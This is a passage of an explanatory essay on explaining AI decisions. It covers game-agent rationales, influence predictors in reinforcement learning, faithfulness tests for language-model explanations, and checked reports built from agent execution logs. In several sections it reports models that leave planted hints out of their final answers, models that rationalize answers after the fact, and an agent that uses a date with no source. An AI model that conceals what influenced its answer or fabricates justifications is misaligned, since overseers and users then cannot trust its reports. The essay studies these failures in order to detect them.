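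The defence is reasonable for a computer-controlled teammate in a game, which was the intended use in the earlier paper. If the teammate suddenly runs off, a believable reason can keep the player interested, and it matters little whether that reason is true. The approach also works with almost any agent, as long as a program can write out the agent's states and actions as text.

The researchers' defence of rationales is much less convincing when the agent has made a mistake. One participant preferred the complete version for a faulty robot because "I could then fix a problem within that reasoning", but the robot may never have reasoned that way. A technician who trusted the rationale could spend days repairing a part that had nothing to do with the failure. Convincing explanations can also lead people to rely on a system when it is wrong. By the researchers' own argument, a failure calls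 for a deeper explanation, so a system that offers rationales should at least label them and direct people to the log.

The 2017 paper did not establish how inaccurate rationales could become before people lost confidence in an agent. The researchers proposed to find out by adding more and more errors to the rationales. Designers should be concerned if confidence barely fell, because that would mean people cannot tell good explanations from bad ones.

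### Recording where the reward came from

Riedl's group, which had helped develop rationales, later looked for a way to keep the everyday language and connect it to the agent's training. *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues, 2025) starts from the problem that a trained agent does not retain the experiences that shaped its choices. Suppose a robot loses points in training for falling down some stairs and so learns to take a longer route. Its network stores only an estimate of total future reward for each possible move, and the lower estimate for the short route contains no record of the stairs.

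Their method trains extra networks, called influence predictors, alongside the agent. There is one for each source of reward, such as the goal or the stairs. The predictors learn from the agent's experiences but have no effect on its choices, so adding them doesn't make it play worse. Each learns a value for taking action *a* in state *s*:

U_c(s, a) = |r_c| + γ max U_c(s′, a′)

Here *c* is the source, r_c is the reward the agent receives from it on this step, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The absolute value turns a penalty into a positive number, so U_c measures how strong the influence is, whether good or bad.

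A move's influence grows as the robot gets closer to the stairs. If the penalty for the stairs is −1 and γ is 0.5, a move that leaves the robot two steps away has an influence of 0.25, a move that leaves it one step away has 0.5, and a move onto the stairs has 1.

Someone who expected the robot to go up can ask why it went down. A simulator plays out both routes, and the program averages the values from each source's predictor along each route. It leaves out sources with similar averages on both routes because they don't help explain the choice. If the stairs have much more influence on the upper route, the program fills in a template: "If I go up, I fear falling down the stairs; going down feels safer."

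The robot isn't afraid. The designers wrote the template and supplied the phrase about falling down the stairs, but the predictors determined that the answer would mention the stairs. The listener can act on that information, for example by blocking the stairs off. The answer is also contrastive, since it compares the robot's route with the one the person expected.

### Could people predict the agent?

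Alabdulkarim and colleagues tested whether their explanations helped people predict what an agent would do. In the first of two studies, 81 people watched an agent cross a simple grid towards a green square. Some of the coloured shapes on the grid were dangerous, but participants didn't know which. They guessed whether the agent would go up or down, and the researchers arranged for everyone's first guess to be wrong. After seeing the right answer, with or without an explanation, participants made two more predictions.

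| Explanation | Both predictions correct | Participants who described it as useful |
|---|---|---|
| Experiential explanation | 85.71% | 80.95% |
| Average expected reward on each route | 66.67% | 47.62% |
| Heat map of expected reward | 63.16% | 31.58% |
| None | 55.00% | Not applicable |

Only the difference from no explanation was statistically significant. Each group had only about 20 people, so the study could easily have missed a real advantage of experiential explanations over the other explanations. They also received the highest average ratings on every question except trust.

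The second study used Crafter, a two-dimensional game based on Minecraft, in which the agent had to gather materials and make tools to reach a diamond. It had 15 influence predictors, for things such as wood, coal and health. The researchers replaced the game's pictures, for example showing trees as rocks and zombies as ducks, so that people could not rely on their knowledge of Minecraft.

Ninety-six people took part. Those who received experiential explanations were right 40.63% of the time before seeing one and 71.88% afterwards. People who instead saw the agent's value for each option stayed at 28.13%, and those with no explanation went from 37.50% to 34.38%. The experiential group also made smaller errors when ranking the factors that influenced the agent.

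These results are better evidence than a satisfaction rating, but the Crafter test favoured the new method. The correct answer was the option connected with the strongest influence, and the experiential explanations listed the strongest influences, so participants may have succeeded partly by remembering what they had just read. In a harder test, participants would predict the agent's moves in a new part of the map, and researchers would compare the predictions with what the agent did there.

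The two studies compared experiential explanations with numbers, a heat map or no explanation, but not with rationales. The 2017 study had found that people prefer sentences to numbers, so some of the higher satisfaction ratings may come from the wording. Wording alone would be less likely to improve predictions on the grid, because participants needed to learn which shapes were dangerous.

### How closely the predictors follow the agent

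The researchers tested faithfulness separately. They added the predictors' values for good influences, subtracted those for bad ones, and checked whether the agent chose the action with the highest total. On the grid, it did so 72% of the time. Agreement rose to 83% in places where at least one influence was above 0.1, and it passed 90% at higher thresholds. In Crafter, agreement was 73.35%.

The combined predictors would therefore have chosen a different action than the agent about a quarter of the time. Many of these disagreements may occur where no reward is nearby and the choice hardly matters. Still, a developer could run the same check before each explanation and have the system report that it has no reliable answer when the predictors and the agent disagree.

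In Crafter, the combined values also differed from the agent's own estimates by only 3.13% on average. This is reassuring but not very surprising, because an agent's expected total reward is the sum of the expected rewards from each source. If networks learn those parts from the same experiences, their estimates should roughly add up to the total.

An explanation can agree with the policy about which action to take and still give the wrong cause. The formula takes the maximum over later actions, so the stairs predictor estimates how much of the penalty an agent could collect by heading straight for the stairs. This estimate roughly reflects how close the stairs are, but the trained policy may have learned to avoid that part of the map for another reason, such as a habit from early training. The predictors are trained on the rewards and the agent's experiences, without access to the policy's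 internals.

Influence predictors would still distinguish some agents that a rationale network could not. If two agents had trained with different dangerous shapes, their influence predictors would differ even when both agents went up. For a single agent, a developer could block the stairs in the simulator and see whether the agent now takes the short route. If it still goes the long way, the stairs may not have been the reason, although a policy can also behave oddly because it has never encountered blocked stairs.

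The method is harder for developers to use than rationales because they need to observe the agent's training, simulate the route it didn't take and separate its rewards into sources that people can recognize. A company that buys a finished agent may be unable to do any of this. It could still record people explaining their moves and use the recordings to train a rationale network, but this reveals less about the agent.

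## Getting a language model to explain a commonsense answer, and checking the explanation

The network that wrote rationales for Frogger did not help choose the moves. A language model can write both an answer and the reason for it, but the two are not necessarily connected. There are three common ways to get the reason.

The model can write its reasoning first and then answer. The reasoning becomes part of the model's input, so it can influence the answer, though it may not. The model can also answer first and write an explanation afterwards. That explanation can't affect the answer, but it may still mention the fact that the model used. Finally, a program can collect supporting statements from the model, work out how they relate to each other and calculate the answer from them.

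### What people asked explanations to do

In *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019) tried the first two ways on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. One of its questions is "While eating a hamburger with friends, what are people trying to do?", with the options "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion".

They first collected human explanations in a dataset called CoS-E. Each worker saw a question with its correct answer, highlighted the words in the question that justified the answer, and wrote a short explanation. For the hamburger question, one wrote, "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time." The researchers rejected explanations of fewer than four words and replaced uninformative ones, such as claims that the answer was the only correct option. Because the workers were given the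 answer first, even these human explanations are after-the-fact justifications.

The researchers then trained one language model, GPT, to write similar explanations, and another, BERT, to answer the questions. In their main version, GPT wrote an explanation without being given the answer, and BERT used that explanation to choose one. They also tried giving GPT the answer first, but they called the result rationalization and said it could not count as commonsense reasoning.

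BERT answered 63.8% of the development questions correctly without explanations and 72.6% with GPT's. On the final test, the best version scored 64.7%, while people scored 95.3%. With human explanations instead, BERT reached 89.8% on the development questions, and it still scored 84.5% when the researchers removed the question. The human explanations were giving away the answers, and 58% of them contained the correct answer word for word. Higher accuracy is therefore poor evidence that an explanation contains a good reason.

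ECQA, which Aggarwal and colleagues published in 2021, covers the same kind of question, but its explanations must also include why the other options are wrong. For a question about where to find wild monkeys, the explanation might be that Thailand has wild areas with monkeys and the other places on the list are not wild.

*Maieutic Prompting* (2022) uses the third way. It starts from the observation that the explanations language models write are often inconsistent with each other and do not guarantee a matching answer. The method prompts a model to explain competing answers, then to explain those explanations, which produces a tree of statements. A MAX-SAT solver, a program that resolves conflicts among logical statements with the smallest total penalty, then selects which ones to treat as true.

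A small version for the hamburger question might contain these statements, with invented weights for how strongly the model supports each:

| Statement | Weight |
|---|---|
| A: Friends eat together to enjoy each other's company | 0.9 |
| B: People eat hamburgers only because they are hungry | 0.3 |
| If A is true, the people are trying to have fun | 0.8 |
| If B is true, they are not trying to have fun | 0.8 |

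The four cannot all hold. Rejecting B carries a penalty of 0.3, while rejecting any of the others carries a penalty of at least 0.8, so the solver rejects B and answers "have fun". The method outperformed other prompting methods, including chain of thought, on three tests of commonsense reasoning and fact checking.

With this method, a reader can see exactly how the statements led to the answer, much as the causal links in a story plan show why an event is in the story. But the weights come from the language model, and the tree does not show why the model strongly supports A. A false statement with a high weight would lead to a wrong answer, even though the reader could follow every step.

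### Whose explanations help a model answer

*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, August 2026) tests whether a model answers better when its prompt contains six solved examples with explanations. It compares explanations written by people, by the model itself, by GPT-4o-mini and by o3-mini. The models answering the questions were GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B and Mistral-7B, all from 2024.

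The table gives their average accuracy in percent on six datasets. One is ECQA, and the others cover whether one sentence follows from another (e-SNLI), sarcasm, true-or-false logic expressions, judgments about what caused an event, and school mathematics (GSM8K). Only ECQA and e-SNLI have human explanations.

| Dataset | No examples | Examples without explanations | Chain of thought, no examples | Own explanations | Human explanations | GPT-4o-mini's explanations | o3-mini's explanations |
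|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECQA | 76.0 | 79.1 | 75.6 | 75.3 | 77.3 | 79.9 | 78.0 |
| e-SNLI | 59.3 | 72.4 | 59.1 | 71.1 | 72.6 | 70.1 | 60.8 |
| Sarcasm | 56.6 | 58.7 | 75.2 | 55.6 | – | 80.1 | 81.4 |
| Logic expressions | 51.6 | 67.1 | 80.6 | 87.7 | – | 90.0 | 91.6 |
| Causal judgment | 58.7 | 61.9 | 64.8 | 65.0 | – | 65.0 | 65.4 |
| GSM8K | 24.6 | 72.4 | 80.9 | 69.0 | – | 76.8 | 76.5 |

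Explanations helped a great deal with logic expressions and sarcasm, but hardly at all with everyday knowledge. On ECQA, the best explanations raised scores by less than one point over examples alone, and the models' own explanations lowered them by almost four points. One likely reason is that people and models often recall an everyday fact in one step, so there is little for an explanation to add.

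The models' own explanations in this study also differ from what a user would see. The researchers chose examples that the model had got wrong and had it write a new explanation for the correct answer, not the one it had given.

Dhaini and colleagues also attached explanations to the wrong examples. On ECQA, accuracy fell by 12.4 points with GPT-4o-mini's explanations and by 6.2 points with the models' own. With human explanations it rose by 0.2 points, so it is very unlikely that the models were relying on the information those explanations gave about their own examples.

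### Change the input

Suppose a model answers "have fun" and explains that people share meals with friends to enjoy their company. (The model's replies to the hamburger question are invented.) If that is the reason, the friends should matter. A developer can check in four steps:

1. Ask the question several times and record how strongly the model favours each option.
2. Change only the fact on which the explanation depends, here by deleting "with friends".
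3. Ask again, and compare both the answer and the explanation.
4. Restore the friends and change something the explanation does not depend on, such as replacing the hamburger with a pizza.

The explanation passes if the model favours "have fun" less without the friends and about as much with the pizza. It fails if the model favours "have fun" just as much without the friends and changes its explanation to say that a hamburger is a treat.

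The explanation would probably fail on this question. "Tasty" is not something people can try to do, and nobody tries to get indigestion, so the options almost give the answer away. The developer could replace them with "save money" and "finish quickly", which are believable aims for someone eating alone. Even then, a failure would not prove that the friends had played no part, because there might have been two good reasons for the model's answer, either of which was enough to produce it.

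Dhaini and colleagues used a related approach to score the faithfulness of models' own explanations, but they mostly changed the explanation rather than the question. Their first score averages the results of three tests. One checks whether the model can answer questions based on the explanation. Another checks whether its answer changes after it reads a version rewritten to support a different option. In the third, the researchers delete the five words the model identified as most important and check whether it now reports having too little information. Their second score uses one test, in which the model edits the explanation as little as possible to support another option. The original explanation counts as faithful if the model then chooses that option in a new session.

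These scores measure whether a model follows an explanation it is given. A model that accepted every explanation would pass the rewriting tests, regardless of what had produced its first answer. The deletion test has the opposite problem, because the model still has the question. The four models answered 76% of ECQA questions without any explanation, so a model that reported having too little information to answer would often be wrong.

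### Plant a hint

A developer who adds a misleading hint to the question knows of at least one influence on the answer, and can check whether the explanation mentions it.

1. Ask the hamburger question several times to make sure that the model reliably answers "have fun".
2. Add a hint that points to a wrong option, such as "A professor of nutrition thinks the answer is indigestion."
3. Keep the result only if the model switches to "indigestion".
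4. Look for the hint in the model's reasoning and in its final answer.

The model passes if it writes that it chose "indigestion" because of the professor's opinion, and fails if it writes instead that hamburgers are greasy and greasy food upsets the stomach. If it still answers "have fun", the test provides no evidence about the explanation.

Turpin and colleagues tested models with such hints in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites them for the idea of post-hoc rationalization, in which a model settles on an answer and then writes a plausible justification that does not reflect how it got there.

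By 2025, developers were training reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they reply. According to *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), a 2025 Anthropic study found that two of these models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, still often left out what had influenced them, mentioning some kinds of hint as little as 25% of the time.

Reasoning models produce two texts that a developer can search for the hint, the thinking and the final answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) compared the two and found that three models often acknowledged hints in one and almost never in the other:

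| Model | Acknowledged the hint in its thinking | Acknowledged it in its answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |

A user who saw only the answers would almost never learn about the hint. The figures show that the hint is usually missing, which the paper describes as suppression, but the model may have learned to write short answers that leave out most of its thinking. Either way, someone investigating a mistake from the answer alone would usually not find out about the hint.

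Acknowledgement rates also depend on the judge. In *Lie to Me*, one automatic judge found 69.7% of the explanations faithful and another found 82.6%. The two differed by 43 percentage points on sycophancy hints, which tempt a model to agree with somebody. For example, if a model writes, "The professor says indigestion, but let me think for myself," and then argues for indigestion, one judge could count that as admitting the hint's influence and another could count it as denying it. Sun and colleagues left hint tests out of their study because the results are so sensitive to the choice of judge.

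A model that mentions a hint in the question when explaining its answer may still leave out other influences. For example, models mostly didn't mention the hints that Hao and colleagues inserted into the models' reasoning. In real use, no one has planted a hint, so people checking an explanation don't know which influences to look for.

### Cut or corrupt the written reasoning

The third check is whether the answer depends on the written reasoning. Lanham and colleagues proposed several versions in 2023, and Sun and colleagues used four. Suppose the model writes, "People share meals with friends to enjoy their company. That is a way of having fun." The developer edits this text, has the model continue from it where necessary, and asks for the answer again.

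| Edit | What the model now reads | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut it short | "People share meals with friends" | It favours "have fun" less | It is just as sure |
| Add a mistake | "People share meals with enemies", after which it writes the rest again | It favours "have fun" less | It is just as sure |
| Replace it with dots | A row of dots | It favours "have fun" less | It is just as sure |
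| Paraphrase it | "Friends eat together because they like being with each other", after which it writes the rest again | It is about as sure as before | Its answer changes |

Sun and colleagues measured the effect as *z* − *z*′, where *z* is the model's score for its original answer before the edit and *z*′ is the score for that same answer afterwards. The scores of all the options add up to 1. If the score for "have fun" falls from 0.90 to 0.20, the difference is 0.70 and the answer depended heavily on the written reasoning. A fall to 0.85 gives a difference of only 0.05, which means the answer hardly depended on it.

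They tested three small models on two datasets. OpenBookQA requires elementary science facts and everyday knowledge, while LogiQA contains logic puzzles. The average falls in score, before any further training, were very different:

| Model | OpenBookQA, a third of the reasoning cut | OpenBookQA, dots | LogiQA, a third of the reasoning cut | LogiQA, dots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-4B | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
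| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The models relied on their written reasoning for the logic puzzles, but on the everyday questions their confidence in their answers was almost as high when they had only a row of dots to read. Discussing another of their results, Sun and colleagues suggest that models can answer OpenBookQA questions by recalling facts, bypassing faulty reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* cites a 2026 study with a similar finding. It examined models' internal activity and found that some settled on an answer early but kept writing out their reasoning.

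Commonsense answers seem to depend least on the model's written reasoning, which makes that reasoning less useful for explaining them. Larger models might behave differently. Text that fails the test may also still give the right reason for an answer. For example, a model could recall that friends enjoy eating together, answer on that basis, and then write the same fact down, in which case the answer would not depend on the text.

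### Why the checks disagree

An explanation can pass one of these checks and fail another. Suppose the professor's hint leads the model to write about greasy food, and that reasoning leads it to answer "indigestion". The explanation fails the hint test because it never mentions the professor, but it passes the cutting test because the answer depends on the reasoning about greasy food. Both results are correct, since the hint influenced the answer through the reasoning.

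The two scores that Dhaini and colleagues used disagreed on 50% of explanations overall and 48% of those for ECQA. Random labels would also disagree half the time, although the comparison is rough because the scores do not label equal numbers of explanations as faithful. Neither score reliably identified useful explanations. On ECQA, prompts with the explanations ranked highest by the second score raised accuracy by 2.2 points compared with a random selection, while prompts with the lowest-ranked ones raised it by 4.6 points.

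Sun and colleagues approached the disagreement by training. If the measures all capture the same quality, a model trained to do better on one should also do better on the rest. They call their method FaithMATE, and it forms a chapter of Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*. It works as follows:

1. The model writes 40 chains of thought for each question.
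2. The researchers score them all with one faithfulness measure and keep the best and the worst.
3. They train the model either to imitate the best or to prefer the best to the worst.
4. They test the trained model on every measure.

They used six measures, four of which were the edits to the reasoning described above. The fifth compares the words in the question that influenced the answer with those that influenced the reasoning. The sixth trains the model to forget the content of one reasoning step, such as that people share meals with friends in the hamburger question, and checks whether its answer changes. This unlearning test takes about 20 minutes per question on a powerful processor, while cutting the text takes a twentieth of a second.

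| Measure used in training | Measure used to test the result | Cases that improved |
|---|---|---|
| One of the four edits | Another edit, on OpenBookQA | 45 of 72 |
| One of the four edits | Another edit, on LogiQA | 51 of 72 |
| One of the four edits | Unlearning, on both datasets | 40 of 48 |
| Unlearning | The other five, on OpenBookQA | 24 of 30 |
| Unlearning | The other five, on LogiQA | 23 of 25 |

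About half the cases would improve by chance even if training had no effect on the other measures, so 45 of 72 is a weak result. Training on the unlearning test carried over more consistently, and Sun and colleagues recommend it as the better target. But the last row looks better than it should. They left out one of the Llama models because its training had worked badly, and that model improved on only one of the five measures. Including it would make the result 24 of 30, the same as on OpenBookQA. Most of the gains were also small, typically a few hundredths on scales that run up to 1.

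Two of the tests seemed to conflict. When the researchers trained models to respond to mistakes, the models did worse on paraphrasing in 8 of 12 cases. They think this is because the paraphrasing test rewards a model for keeping its answer, while the other tests reward it for changing its answer. A model that ignored its own reasoning would therefore pass the paraphrasing test perfectly and fail the rest. The conflict was clearer when they combined two trained versions of Llama. The result for cutting the text rose from 0.12 to 0.38 and the result for dots from 0.15 to 0.38, but paraphrasing affected the model's answers more than before.

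A developer should therefore report each check separately and say what it tested, since an average would hide these conflicts. Sun and colleagues do not claim that any of their measures is valid. All of the measures also need a question with fixed options. When a model explains why a character in its story leaves home, there is no list of answers to check for a change.

### What an unfaithful explanation is worth

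Some people would conclude that an explanation that fails these checks is worthless, because it reveals nothing about how the system reached its answer and people can still trust it.

Others would reply that an explanation also makes claims about the world, which a reader can check regardless of where they came from. Suppose the model answers "indigestion" and explains that greasy food upsets the stomach. A reader can see that this is true but doesn't show that anybody is *trying* to get indigestion, so they can reject the answer without learning about the professor.

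This reply holds only if the model writes down its mistake and the reader knows enough to notice it. People often ask for an explanation because they do not know the answer. Even the reader who rejected "indigestion" would still not know how to prevent the next mistake. They might try to teach the model more about food, when a sentence in the prompt had caused the mistake.

An answer can be right even when its explanation is flawed. In one of Sun and colleagues' examples, a model had to choose a good strategy for improving health and correctly picked a trip to a spa. But it wrote that a spa's main benefits might not amount to better health, which undermined its choice. After training, it gave the same answer and explained that a spa trip involves rest, which is good for health.

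The second explanation is clearly better to read, and it may be more faithful. But Sun and colleagues found that in such cases, most of the gains shared by several of the text-editing measures came from reasoning that agreed better with the answer. Such training could teach a model to remove the contradictions that would make a reader suspicious, even when the answer is wrong. An obvious error in an explanation gives a reader grounds to doubt the answer, but the absence of visible errors is a much weaker reason to trust it, especially if the model was trained to avoid contradicting itself.

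## Turning the log of an agent's run into a readable account

A tool-using agent leaves a log of its run, so an explanation doesn't have to depend on the reasons the agent gives. Investigators need that log, but most people could not read one. In one recent experiment, some logs and their instructions totaled more than 250,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

A language model given an agent's log and asked what happened may produce a fluent but wrong answer, and a reader can only find out by checking the log. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026) puts a checked report between the log and the readable account. Every claim in the report about what the agent knew or assumed must point to a place in the log, and the language model that writes the account is given only the report.

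### Building the report

The method needs only the log, so it can work with many kinds of agent. It has six steps:

1. A program puts the log into a standard form that separates what the agent produced, such as notes and search terms, from what its tools returned.
2. A language model splits the user's request into requirements that somebody could check one at a time. Some are facts the answer must contain, and others concern its format.
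3. For each step of the run, a language model proposes which requirements the agent treats as met, judging by its next action, and what evidence the log holds for each. Every proposal must cite a log entry.
4. Fixed rules discard proposals that cite a missing or unsuitable entry. An optional check tests whether the cited text really supports the claim.
5. Fixed rules compare the agent's behaviour with the evidence and label the match or mismatch.
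6. A language model turns the finished report into a short account of each step and a summary of the run.

The evidence can be internal, meaning something the agent itself wrote, or external, meaning something a tool returned. For a requirement *r* after step *t*, the label is

γ_t(r) = f(β_t(r), ε_t^int(r), ε_t^ext(r))

where β is 1 if the agent acts as if the requirement is met, and the two ε terms are 1 if the log holds internal or external evidence for it. Otherwise each is 0, which gives 2³ = 8 combinations.

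In an invented example, someone asks an agent how many days passed between the town library's opening and the new bridge's. One requirement is to find the date the bridge opened. The table shows what each combination would mean for that requirement.

| Acts as if it has the date | Internal evidence | External evidence | Label | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Fully Grounded | A page gave the date, and the agent noted it and used it |
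| Yes | Yes | No | Self Grounded | The agent wrote down a date and used it, but no page gave it |
| Yes | No | Yes | Externally Grounded | A page gave the date, and the agent used it without noting it |
| No | No | No | Genuine Gap | Nothing has given the date, and the agent is still looking |
| Yes | No | No | Ungrounded | The agent used a date that appears nowhere earlier in the log |
| No | Yes | No | Missed Internal Evidence | The agent had noted the date but went on looking |
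| No | No | Yes | Missed External Evidence | A page gave the date, but the agent went on looking |
| No | Yes | Yes | Missed Recognition | A page gave the date and the agent noted it, but it went on looking |

Vineis and colleagues count the first four as matches between behaviour and evidence and the last four as mismatches.

### A date with no source

The agent's run might go like this:

| Step | What the agent did | What came back | Label for the bridge's date |
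|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searched for the library | A page with the opening date, 3 May 1998 | Genuine Gap |
| 2 | Searched for the bridge | A page about its length and cost, with no opening date | Ungrounded |
| 3 | Asked a calculator for the days between 3 May and 20 June 1998 | 48 | See below |
| 4 | Answered "48 days" | – | – |

The label for step 2 depends on what the agent did at step 3. It entered 20 June in the calculator as if it knew when the bridge had opened, although nothing in the log supports that date.

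A model that summarized the raw log might write that the agent looked up both dates and calculated the difference. A reader would have no reason to question this. An account based on the report would show that the agent used 20 June 1998 without a recorded source.

The date could still be correct, since the agent's language model may have learned it in training, which the log would not show. Vineis and colleagues do not claim to judge whether an answer is right, so "Ungrounded" means that the date needs checking, not that it is false.

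Some of the other labels can also be misleading. If the agent had first written "the bridge opened on 20 June 1998" in its notes, step 2 would have been labeled Self Grounded, which counts as a match, even though the date was made up. Tool inputs also count as internal evidence, so the date in the calculator could change the label at step 3 from Ungrounded to Self Grounded. A claim labeled Self Grounded therefore still needs a source. Conversely, an agent that finds a date and sensibly looks for a second source could be labeled Missed External Evidence.

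### How well the method worked

Vineis and colleagues tested the method on 548 logs. They ran each of two agents on 116 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, and on 100 from HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several articles. One agent was a ReAct agent, which alternates between reasoning and using tools, and the other planned, acted and reflected in a loop. They took another 116 logs from TRAIL, a public collection in which a different agent had worked on the same GAIA questions. The language model Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote all the explanations.

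Each system had 20 attempts to produce an account. Working from the raw log, the model failed to produce one for 99 of the 548 runs, while the full method had no failures. Some of the 99 logs were too long for the free Gemini plan the researchers used, so a model that accepts longer texts would probably fail less often. Failures were also more common on harder tasks. The model failed on 40 of the ReAct agent's 116 GAIA logs but only one of its 100 HotpotQA logs.

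To test accuracy, human annotators built their own reports directly from 32 of the logs. The researchers then calculated the share of requirement entries in the human report, across all steps, that the generated report reproduced. For comparison, they gave a model the same log, requirements and format and had it fill in the whole report at once.

| Agent | Full method | Direct prompting |
|---|---|---|
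| ReAct | 0.904 | 0.075 |
| Plan-and-act | 0.842 | 0.057 |
| TRAIL | 0.644 | 0.046 |

The TRAIL logs mostly contain the agent's reasoning and don't explicitly show its external tool calls, which may be why the method did worse on them. If so, the method's accuracy depends heavily on what developers record.

The gap between the two columns probably exaggerates the difference in understanding. One wrong label or citation made a whole entry wrong, and a model that fills in hundreds of linked fields at once has many chances to make an error. The annotators also used the method's own scheme, so their agreement with the method shows that the program can apply the scheme, but not that the scheme includes what people need to know. For instance, it has no place for the options the agent considered and rejected, which Langley and colleagues thought an agent should be able to report.

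The ratings of the finished accounts are therefore more informative. The table shows the share of accounts that people rated positively on each question. For faithfulness, partial agreement counts as positive.

| Source of the account | Number of accounts | Faithful to the log | Complete | Well written | Good overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checked report | 32 | 100% | 94% | 94% | 97% |
| Report from direct prompting | 31 | 87% | 48% | 87% | 55% |
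| Raw log | 23 | 48% | 70% | 57% | 22% |

Accounts based on the raw log usually seemed complete, but about half were unfaithful. A reader without the log probably wouldn't have noticed a gap. In the middle row, reports that had failed on almost every entry still led to accounts that were mostly faithful, though often incomplete. This supports the suspicion about the first test.

The evidence is limited. The 32 logs came from only 12 questions, so many of them describe different agents working on the same task. All the tasks were also question answering, where an agent that has found a fact usually doesn't need to find it again. In Zork, however, an agent can pick up a lamp and later drop it. The method can mark a requirement as open again, but the experiment didn't test this with games or robots.

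Vineis and colleagues also had a language model, Muse Spark 1.2, rate the accounts. It was much more lenient than people, giving 83% of the accounts based on raw logs a positive overall rating, while people gave 22% of them one. It did better when it could compare an account with the checked report, flagging 14 of the 16 accounts that people had found unfaithful. But the published percentages imply that it flagged about 34 accounts in all, so roughly 20 were false alarms. A developer could use such a judge to choose which accounts a person should check, but not to approve accounts.

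### Writing and grading the account

Even when the report is correct, someone has to decide how the account should read. Most research on this starts from a single prediction and its SHAP values, which measure how much each input contributed to the prediction. A list of SHAP values is much simpler than a log, but a model can distort either when turning it into sentences.

*Explingo* (Zytek, Pido and colleagues, 2024) divides the work between a narrator and a grader, both based on GPT-4o. In one example, a house's living area of 2,090 square feet adds $16,382.07 to its predicted price, and the narrator writes that it adds about $16,400. The user supplies a few sample explanations for the narrator to imitate in style.

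The grader calculates a total score of up to 16:

G = 4A + 2C + F + S

A is accuracy (0 or 1), C is completeness (0 to 2), F is how closely the style matches the samples (0 to 4), and S is brevity, based on the word count (0 to 4). If an explanation scores too low, the system can hide it and show the original chart. A system that explains agents could likewise fall back on the structured report.

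The grader agreed with human labels for accuracy on 96% of 50 test explanations, and with labels for completeness on 96% of another 50. But Zytek and colleagues had used these same explanations to revise the grader's instructions until agreement reached at least 95%, so the figures don't show how well it would grade new ones.

The grader did make mistakes on other material. For one mushroom, the narrator correctly reported that the lack of a smell and the broad gills had both pushed the model towards predicting "poisonous", but the grader marked this wrong. Zytek and colleagues speculate that GPT-4o's safety training made it cautious about poisonous mushrooms. The grader also gave every explanation in one set about computer files zero for accuracy, possibly because they used phrases such as "the larger file size" and the grader had no information about normal sizes.

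The sample explanations improved style but reduced accuracy. With each quality scored out of 4, explanations written without samples averaged 4.0 for accuracy, 2.5 for style and 0.9 for brevity. With five hand-written samples, style rose to 3.6 and brevity to 3.7, but accuracy fell to 3.1. The best total came from using one hand-written sample and three generated ones that the grader had already approved, which kept accuracy at 3.8. Some of the drop in accuracy may be due to the grader's errors, but the result still supports using few samples and checking their facts.

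### Measuring how much it reads like a story

Explingo's grader gives higher scores to explanations that resemble the user's samples, so if the samples are lists, the explanations will be lists too. Cedro and Martens (2026), in *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations*, share Riedl's view that explanations should be narratives. They list four properties of a narrative: continuous structure, causes and effects, fluency, and varied vocabulary.

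They propose seven automatic measures of these properties. All seven use perplexity, which is how surprising a language model finds a text. The simplest one shuffles the sentences and calculates

(perplexity after shuffling − perplexity before) / perplexity before

Order matters in a story, so shuffling a story should make it much more surprising. In an example about a loan applicant, shuffling raised the perplexity of a narrative from 15.10 to 22.89 and that of a list of the same factors from 4.65 to 6.49, giving scores of 0.52 and 0.40.

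Five other measures estimate how quickly the text becomes predictable as sentences are added. Each fits a curve, y = A·rˣ + C, to the perplexity of the first *x* sentences, then divides *r* by the square of a feature of the wording, such as the share of connectives. Lower scores indicate a stronger narrative. On the measure that uses connectives, the loan narrative scored 16.55 and the list scored 25.10.

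The seventh measure divides the square of the share of distinct word pairs by the natural logarithm of the perplexity, and higher is better. The narrative scored 0.31 and the list 0.25.

Cedro and Martens also wrote a paragraph of nonsense, with sentences such as "Thus, the model works, and the final decision stands." It scored about as well as the real narrative on most standard measures of text quality, and they present this as a reason to use their own measures. But the nonsense also scores the same as the real narrative on their seventh measure, 0.31, when calculated from their published figures for the nonsense of 0.94 for distinct word pairs and 17.37 for perplexity. The nonsense is also full of phrases such as "therefore" and "as a result", which raise the score on another of their measures.

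Across six datasets, fixed templates generally scored worse on the measures than freely written text. Cedro and Martens also turned the four properties into rules for a language model to follow. The rules made little difference to the ranking of XAIstories, a system whose prompt already asked for a narrative.

None of the seven measures compares the text with the facts, so they can miss errors that would mislead readers. In one published example, the model had rated an applicant a good credit risk. The applicant's age, rented home and loan length all had negative SHAP values, so all three had pushed the prediction in the same direction. The account that GPT-4.1 wrote under the four rules has a beginning, a middle and an end, but it wrongly says that age lowers the risk while renting and the loan length raise it. It also concludes that the size of the loan tipped the prediction towards higher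 risk, when the model had predicted the opposite.

### When better writing changes the facts

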